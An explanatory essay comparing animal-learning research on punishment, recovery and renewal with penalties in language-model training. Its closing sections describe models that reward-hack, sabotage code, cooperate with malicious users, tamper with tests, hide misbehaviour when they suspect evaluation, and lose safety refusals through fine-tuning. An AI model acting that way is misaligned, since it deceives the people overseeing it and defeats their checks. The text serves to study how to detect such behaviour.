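where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the numbers of responses, *P* and *R* are the total punishers and rewards, and *a* and *s* measure the person's sensitivity to each. For the example of 60 and 30 rewards with 20 punishers each, it predicts a share of 0.73 if both sensitivities are 1. Like the subtractive model, it predicts that equal punishment strengthens the preference for the richer response and that proportional punishment leaves it unchanged. It makes these predictions without subtracting anything, so the choices in the earlier experiments don't prove that animals subtract punishers from rewards.

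By contrast, Lie and Alsop found in a human experiment that punishment weakened the preference for the answer that earned more points, as the competitive model predicts. Students judged whether a display contained more blue or yellow objects, and needed a certain number of points to end the session. They earned points for correct answers, and one group also lost points for errors, equally often on either side. Making one answer earn more points shifted responses toward it with a slope of 0.36 without deductions and 0.15 with them.

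The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), and the two groups had only about a dozen students between them. The task may also matter. A student who loses a point for answering "blue" learns that the right answer was "yellow", and that information could strengthen the other answer. A pigeon shocked for pecking one key doesn't learn from the shock that the other key would have produced food.

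### Whether a loss outweighs an equal gain

If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, *c* should be greater than 1 even when the amounts are the same. Klapes cites studies of gambles in which a loss affected people's choices about twice as much as an equal gain. In one example, a person chooses between two gambles. The first has a 75% chance of losing $100 and a 25% chance of winning $300, and the second has an even chance of losing or winning $100. Both average zero, but if each lost dollar counts double, they are worth −$75 and −$50, so the person should prefer the second.

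Losses can also have more effect than gains when people learn from experience. WashU's *When it comes to rewards and punishments, which is more effective* describes an experiment in which students judged whether they had heard more clicks in one ear than the other, or seen more flashes on one side of a screen. They gained 5 to 25 cents for a correct answer or lost 5 to 25 cents for a wrong one. Losses had two to three times as much effect as gains. Larger gains made students more likely to repeat a choice, but larger losses did not make them more likely to avoid it. If a 5-cent loss has as much effect as a 25-cent loss, a constant weight *c* on each cent lost cannot describe both.

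Other tasks show the reverse. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* found that people learning which actions to take mostly neglected punishments but stayed sensitive to rewards. This did them little harm, because the rewards alone were enough to learn the best choices. The paper also notes that a punishment treated as worth zero would still discourage an action if people expected a positive result from it.

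Punishment may also change how people respond to rewards. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports that people learned more from rewards in settings that also contained punishments. If so, neither equation is quite right, because both assume that a reward's effect does not depend on whether punishment occurs in the same setting.

### What each account implies for the four conditions

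Neither equation includes time, so a delay can affect punishment only by reducing *c*. In the subtractive account, a delayed shock takes less value from the response that caused it. In Dinsmoor's account, the delay makes the sensations of pressing less unpleasant, so turning away brings less relief. Both accounts predict that delay weakens punishment, so the experiments on delay can't distinguish between them.

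In the simplest subtractive account, only the average loss matters, so a rare, severe loss should work as well as a frequent, mild one with the same average. But Zeng and colleagues' players avoided the frequent losses more. A subtractive account can explain this if the effect of a loss grows more slowly than its size. The competitive account explains it more directly, because frequent punishment gives the learner more chances to discover that another response is safer.

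Both accounts allow a stronger shock to have a larger effect, but the equations don't include the animal's history of shocks, so they can't explain why the initial intensity would matter. For the subtractive account to explain it, *c* would have to shrink as the animal gets used to shock. On Dinsmoor's account, a strong first shock may quickly establish a competing habit, while a weak one provides too little relief to do so.

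The accounts differ most on the alternative response. Suppose the punished response earns 60 rewards an hour and produces 20 shocks, with *c* = 1, and an unpunished alternative earns varying amounts. The table shows how much punishment reduces the first response's share:

| Rewards per hour for the alternative | Share without punishment | Reduction, subtractive model | Reduction, competitive model |
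| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.92 | 4% | 24% |
| 30 | 0.67 | 14% | 18% |
| 60 | 0.50 | 20% | 14% |
| 120 | 0.33 | 25% | 10% |

A more richly rewarded alternative makes punishment more effective in the subtractive model but less effective in the competitive model, because the value that punishment adds to the alternative is small compared with the reward it already brings. The experiments with psychiatric patients, and most of Pelloux and colleagues' results with rats, are consistent with the subtractive model. However, these studies mainly compared having an alternative with having none, and nobody measured the value of the behavior available without one, such as resting.

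### Adding rewards and penalties into one score

In language model training, developers combine rewards and penalties by subtracting penalty points from reward points. The weight on the penalty corresponds to *c*. A lost point cancels a gained one exactly unless the developer gives losses extra weight.

The update, however, depends on differences between scores, whereas the matching law depends on ratios. Now let *R* and *P* stand for average points per output instead of events per hour. With two possible outputs, the difference between their scores is the same under both accounts:

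(*R*₁ − *cP*₁) − (*R*₂ − *cP*₂) = (*R*₁ + *cP*₂) − (*R*₂ + *cP*₁).

Subtracting a penalty from one output therefore has the same average effect as adding the same number of points to the other. The experiment that distinguished the two accounts in pigeons would not distinguish them here. If two outputs earn 0.6 and 0.3 points and the grader subtracts 0.2 from each, the difference is still 0.3 and the average update doesn't change.

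That is no longer true if the model can also decline to answer, which earns 0.2 points without a penalty. Declining originally scored lowest of the three options, but the penalties reduce the two answers to 0.4 and 0.1, so declining now scores higher than the second answer. The same penalty on every answer can therefore make the model decline more often while leaving its preference between the answers unchanged.

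A penalty also moves probability to competing outputs, usually those that were already likely. Similarly, when experimenters punished eating or drinking in Dunham's gerbils, most of the animals turned to paper shredding, their most common activity. But the gerbils' alternative activities grew slowly after the punished one had fallen, whereas a language model's competing outputs become more likely in the same update that makes the penalized output less likely. Measuring only the penalized output shows how much probability moved but not where, so developers also need to record which outputs replace it.

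## Recovery, and punishment as a signal of when it applies

The experiments on subtraction and competition measured choices while responses were still being punished. When the shocks stop, a suppressed response often returns, and for decades psychologists took this as evidence that punishment has no lasting effect of its own. The response may return for several reasons, some of which have more to do with what the shock signaled than with how unpleasant it was.

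### Recovery in Estes's rats

Much of the evidence came from William Estes's 1944 monograph. In one experiment, rats were trained to press a bar that delivered food on the first press after every four minutes. A control group and one punished group trained for an hour, and a second punished group trained for five hours. The food then stopped for all the rats. For the first 40 minutes without food, the punished rats received a shock every time they pressed the bar. On each of the next four days, all the rats had an hour with neither food nor shock.

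The control rats pressed less each day, as expected in extinction. The punished rats pressed little during the shocks but more once the shocks had ended. Those with one hour of training returned to the control group's declining rate, while those with five hours rose above it. Estes concluded that punishment doesn't simply speed up extinction, because the punished rats' rates would then have kept falling. The five-hour group's result is harder to interpret because those rats had five times as much training as the controls and might have pressed more even without the shocks.

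Estes suspected that fear of the surroundings had suppressed lever pressing. In another experiment, he shocked rats for every press during ten minutes without food. Some then spent two hours in the box with the lever removed, while the others stayed out of it. The first group's pressing recovered much faster over the next six hours of testing. These rats had probably lost some of their fear of the box, since without a lever they couldn't have learned that pressing was now safe.

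### Shock as a sign of food or no food

Azrin and Holz offered a different explanation in 1966. Estes's rats had received shocks only when food was unavailable, so the shock could have become a discriminative stimulus for the absence of food. When the shocks stopped, conditions again resembled those in which pressing had produced food, and the rats resumed pressing. On this account, the rats' recovery doesn't show that punishment is weak or temporary.

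Holz and Azrin showed in 1961 that a shock can signal that food is available. *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule* (Kling, 1970) describes the procedure. Each day the pigeons had one session in which pecks earned food every two minutes on average and every peck also produced a shock. In a second session, pecks produced neither. The shocks at first cut the pecking rate by about half, but the rate later returned to its earlier level. After three weeks, the experimenters added shocks for ten minutes in the middle of the session without food. The birds pecked faster and faster, then slowed down when the shocks stopped. Because shocks had previously occurred only in the session with food, they now increased the pecking they followed.

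The experimenters also reversed the arrangement, so that shocks came only in the session without food. When they then left the shocks out of that session, pecking increased. Estes had found the same pattern, but here food had come only when there were no shocks, so the birds had good reason to treat the end of shock as a sign of food.

What a shock signals matters most when the shock is mild. Kling describes a 1967 experiment by Murray and Nevin in which pressing a left bar turned on a light, and pressing a right bar while the light was on could produce water. Half the time, the press that turned on the light also produced a shock. The animals pressed the left bar more than they had before any shocks when a 0.4 milliampere (mA) shock meant water was available, and mostly pressed it less when the shock meant there would be no water. A 0.8 mA shock suppressed pressing substantially whatever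 it signaled.

*Interactions between the discriminative and aversive properties of punishment* (Holz and Azrin, 1962) compared shock with a harmless stimulus that also followed each response. Mild shocks affected responding much as the harmless stimulus did. Stronger shocks suppressed responding more than the harmless stimulus did when food was unavailable, and increased it less when food was available. Whatever the shock's intensity, responding rose sharply after a shock that had signaled no food, but not after a harmless stimulus that had signaled the same thing. If the signal alone explained Estes's result, the harmless stimulus should have produced a similar rise.

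Kling's own experiment found no signaling effect. Rats earned food for every third press while a light was on. In the dark they needed 33 presses, which they almost never completed, so they got almost no food. For 14 days, three of the rats received a mild shock for every press in the light. Kling then moved the shock to the dark periods. If the shock had become a sign of food, the rats should have pressed more in the dark, but their rate kept falling. Kling's preferred explanation is that the rats could already tell from the light when food was available, so the shock added no information. Shock may therefore become a signal mainly when nothing else serves as one.

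Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2022), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, returned to Estes's design with two extra groups. All their rats earned food in the first phase only:

| Group | Phase 1, food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estes's order | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| Shock in the first two phases | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
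| Alternating shock | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |

In Estes's order, both explanations predict more pressing when the shock ends in phase 3. They predict different results for the alternating group, whose rats had received shocks only while food was available. When the shock returned in phase 3, these rats should have pressed more if it was a sign of food and less if it was mainly unpleasant.

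Shahan and colleagues found some evidence that punishment acted as a signal in the group that followed Estes's order. All the other changes appeared to come from adding or removing something unpleasant. So Azrin and Holz were probably right about part of Estes's result, but the signal explains less than they proposed.

Shahan and colleagues also question why recovery should count against punishment, since a rewarded response declines when the reward ends. Psychologists had contrasted punishment, whose effects they considered temporary, with reward, which they thought strengthened a response directly. If reward and punishment both work only while the animal has reason to expect them, recovery after punishment is the counterpart of extinction after reward.

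### How long suppression lasts

Stronger punishment generally suppresses behavior for longer. Estes found that suppression lasted longer with more intense shocks and with longer periods of punishment, and Solomon described outcomes that ranged from brief suppression to no observable recovery. Rats punished at fixed intervals also took longer to recover between sessions when the shocks were stronger.

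An equipment failure in Kling's experiment gave three rats shocks at 110 volts instead of the planned 34. They had been pressing more than 27 times a minute, and they stayed below one press a minute for all eight sessions. Three other rats, shocked at 34 volts, slowed by 19% to 57% at first, and two of them fully recovered while the shocks continued.

Recovery also depends on how regularly the punisher is delivered. In Azrin, Holz and Hake's experiment, pigeons recovered suddenly after the shocks stopped if every peck had been shocked, but more gradually if only some had been. A bird shocked for every peck can notice the change after a single peck, while a bird used to one shock in 100 pecks has to peck much longer before it can tell that the shocks have stopped. Intermittent punishment may therefore suppress a response less while it lasts, but its effect may take longer to wear off.

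A response that has returned to its old rate can still be affected by punishment. Kling describes a 1966 experiment by Rachlin in which pigeons received mild shocks for pecking under one colored light but not under another. Their pecking under the first light recovered almost completely. But when the food stopped and the shocks continued, they gave up pecking sooner under that light than under the other. The effect of the shocks became visible once there was less reward to offset it. The birds also recovered less each time Rachlin reintroduced the shocks after a break.

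Estes's later theory, from 1967, explains why recovery might be slow and then overshoot. It assumes that the animal expects both food and shock, and that each expectation weakens only when the animal responds and the event doesn't follow. A rat that has stopped pressing therefore learns neither that the shocks have ended nor that the food has. Suppose the control rats keep pressing and their probability of responding falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The punished rats have pressed so little that their probability would still be 0.7 if they expected no shock. If their expectation of shock then drops to 0.2, they respond with a probability of 0.7 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.56, compared with 0.3 for the controls.

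The theory predicts no overshoot if each trial continues until the animal responds, because both groups then get the same number of chances to learn that the food has stopped. It also predicts that after very strong shocks, recovery may come too late for any overshoot to appear.

Critics of punishment have nevertheless continued to argue that it works only temporarily. Murray Sidman made this argument in *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989), and also warned about aggression, escape and resistance to the person who punishes. Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, reexamined these claims against the data. They considered the concerns reasonable but found little strong evidence that the problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment. They also called for theories that predict when suppression will last.

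### Renewal in another setting

A suppressed response can also return if the animal moves somewhere else, without any change in the punishment. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in chamber A. The experimenter then punishes pressing in chamber B, which has different walls, floor and smell, until the rat nearly stops. Back in A, the rat presses again, even if pressing no longer produces food. Psychologists call this renewal. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that it also occurs in a third chamber where the rat has been neither trained nor punished, so leaving the place of punishment can be enough to bring the response back.

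Several experiments count against fear of chamber B as the explanation for this, although a rat that presses less because it is frightened should also press more once it leaves. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* cites studies in which rats received as many shocks as punished rats, at the same times, regardless of what they did. These shocks had no lasting effect on their responding for food or cocaine in chamber B. This design has the bias that Church identified, but the difference between the groups was large.

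Bouton and Schepers (2015) tested the fear explanation more directly by training two responses. Rats learned one response in chamber A and were punished for it in chamber B, and learned the other in B and were punished for it in A. Both chambers therefore had the same history of food and shock, yet each response returned only in the chamber where the rat had learned it. The rats had learned something specific to each response and place, which general fear of either chamber can't explain.

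Renewal was already well known from extinction. In direct comparisons, the response returned about equally strongly after punishment and after extinction. It also recovered to a similar extent after either procedure when the rat spent a week away from the chamber. By these measures, the effect of punishment is no more durable than that of extinction, even when punishment has suppressed the response faster and further.

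When food becomes available again, rats quickly resume pressing after extinction, but after punishment they take about as long as they did to learn the response originally. This is probably because the punished rats learned to hold back while presses still produced food, so the return of food changes little for them. The other rats learned to stop while food was absent, so its return restores the conditions in which pressing produced food. This difference matters for treating addiction because people usually have to abstain while the drug is still available.

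Similar behavior may also depend on different brain processes. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that temporarily inactivating the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about good and bad outcomes, reduced the return of cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment. Inactivating the lateral hypothalamus reduced the return of alcohol seeking after both.

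Some signals are present before the animal responds, such as the chamber or a colored light that stays on while punishment is in force. It is surprisingly hard to show that an animal uses such a signal. *Stimulus control of punishment effects* (Doughty, Doughty and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 67 experiments on punishment and discrimination. Only five clearly showed that a preceding signal controlled suppression. Seven showed that the punisher itself controlled it, with the animals slowing down only after the first shock. The other 55 were ambiguous, often because the experimenters had not ruled out fear or had reported only overall response rates.

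One experiment in the review shows how a reaction to shocks can be mistaken for learning what a signal means. Weisman (1975) gave pigeons a shock for every peck when a white line appeared on a green key, but never when the key was plain green. The birds pecked less when the line was present, mostly because they were reacting to the shocks. When Weisman then showed them the line without shocks, they started slowly the first time but soon pecked at a high rate. When pecks at the plain green key produced shocks, the birds slowed down only after a shock had arrived.

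### Whether suppression lasts in a trained model

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a suppressed behavior doesn't recover just because time has passed or the penalties have ended. A model that gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 outputs today will still give one that often in a year, if the prompt and the software stay the same.

Recovery becomes possible if developers resume training. In the earlier calculation, a habit earned 0.2 points more than the alternative, and a penalty of 0.6 points over 100 steps reduced it from 50% of outputs to 17%. If the developer then drops the penalty but keeps training with the same reward, the habit gains 0.2 points of advantage per step instead of losing 0.4, and it returns to 50% after 200 steps. A penalty of 1 point would have reduced it to 8%, and recovery would take 400 steps. Stronger punishment therefore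 delays recovery here too, but only because training has more suppression to reverse.

These figures are averages, and they assume that the model still produces the habit often enough to be rewarded for it. Clay and colleagues' models didn't recover the movie quote after training had made it almost impossible, because they never produced it. Estes explained slow recovery in rats in a similar way. In both cases, the behavior has to occur before the new conditions can affect the learner.

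Training on written examples removes that obstacle, since the developer supplies the behavior. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it on ten harmful examples. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. Safety training had therefore made harmful answers rare without removing the model's ability to give them. Suppressed behavior can return when a developer adapts a model for a new purpose, so the developer has to test for it again.

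### Suppression that depends on the situation

Models resemble animals more closely in how their behavior depends on context. A model's probabilities depend on the text it has received, so a behavior can be rare after one kind of prompt and common after another. Penalties directly change the behavior only in situations that appear in training. They change it in other situations to the extent that the model uses the same weights there.

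A small calculation shows how this can leave a gap. Suppose the log odds of a behavior are *s* + *a* in situation A and *s* + *b* in situation B, where *s* is a weight that both situations share. The behavior starts at 50% in both, and the developer penalizes it only in B. Each update lowers *s* and *b* equally, so half of the total change carries over to A:

| Log odds in B | Frequency in B | Log odds in A | Frequency in A |
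| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| −8 | 0.03% | −4 | 1.8% |

When the behavior is penalized only in B, reducing its frequency to 1.8% takes about 48 times as much training in A as in B, because the penalties almost stop once the behavior is rare in B. Penalizing it directly in A would take far less training. Real models have billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance how much two situations share, but the calculation shows that a model can behave much better in training than elsewhere without any strategy or intent.

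Anthropic researchers reported a gap of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that rewarded the cheats. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

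They then applied standard safety training, using human preferences and chat-like prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as one would expect if the standard training had covered too few situations. Telling the model during the coding training that cheating was acceptable also kept the misbehavior from spreading, even though the model still learned to cheat.

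The result resembles renewal, since the model learned to misbehave in coding tasks, training suppressed the misbehavior in chat, and the misbehavior persisted in settings closer to the coding tasks. But the safety training rewarded good answers as well as penalizing bad ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Anthropic's researchers also didn't test whether the misbehavior persisted for the same reason that renewal occurs in rats.

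Safety training can also carry over to new tasks. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% in a broad set of tests that differed from the training tasks. This suggests that training a model on the reasons for a rule may help it apply the rule in new situations, although the experiment didn't compare that method with penalties alone.

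However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that greater awareness of being evaluated made covert actions less frequent, so some of the improvement may not extend to ordinary use. This problem may be hard to avoid. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

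Holz and Azrin's main finding, that a punisher can become a sign of reward, has no direct counterpart in ordinary training, because the model normally doesn't receive its score as input. A closer counterpart could arise when training an agent, if a monitor printed a warning each time the agent tampered with a file, but only in tasks where tampering also earned a high score. The agent could learn to tamper more after a warning, because the warning would identify the tasks where tampering is rewarded. This case is hypothetical, but it follows from the update rule.

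### Narrow generalization and concealment

A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere may have learned good behavior only for situations like those in training. Or it may recognize when someone is checking and hide its bad behavior. Cundy and Gleave's experiment with lie detectors showed that training can produce this kind of concealment, but a difference in behavior between tests and other situations isn't enough to establish that a model is concealing anything.

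Experimenters can separate the explanations by varying the kind of task and the apparent chance of being checked independently. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent for altering tests in short coding exercises, all of which come with a notice that a grader will review the work. The researchers then try the agent on long projects as well, with and without the notice:

| Situation | If the agent learned only about short exercises | If the agent hides tampering from the grader |
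| --- | --- | --- |
| Short exercise, notice | Rarely tampers | Rarely tampers |
| Short exercise, no notice | Rarely tampers | Often tampers |
| Long project, notice | Often tampers | Rarely tampers |
| Long project, no notice | Often tampers | Often tampers |

Even the pattern in the last column wouldn't prove concealment. The notice appeared throughout training, so the agent might have learned to behave well when it sees those words, just as a pigeon can learn to peck less under an orange light without hiding its pecking from the experimenter. The same problem affects the finding that models behave better when they think they are being tested, because training tasks often resemble tests.

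A stronger test would change the consequences the agent expects in ways it hasn't encountered in training. Researchers could tell it in new words that nobody will read the logs, or that the reviewer approves of altered tests. Either statement should affect an agent that tampers whenever it expects to get away with it, but should have little effect on one that has only learned to respond to the familiar notice. Researchers could also keep the prompt the same, alter the internal activations associated with recognizing that it is being tested, and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

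The model's written reasoning can also help show whether it is concealing its behavior. If the model planned to wait until the review was over and then tampered, that would be much better evidence of concealment than a remark that the task looks artificial. Deleting logs or giving a false account of the work would also be evidence of concealment, unless training had happened to reward those actions too. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence against concealment, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that affects its behavior.

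The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the agent has learned too narrowly, penalizing tampering in a wider range of projects should reduce it in similar projects outside training, with or without a notice. If the agent is hiding its tampering, the same training may reduce it only where the agent expects someone to check.
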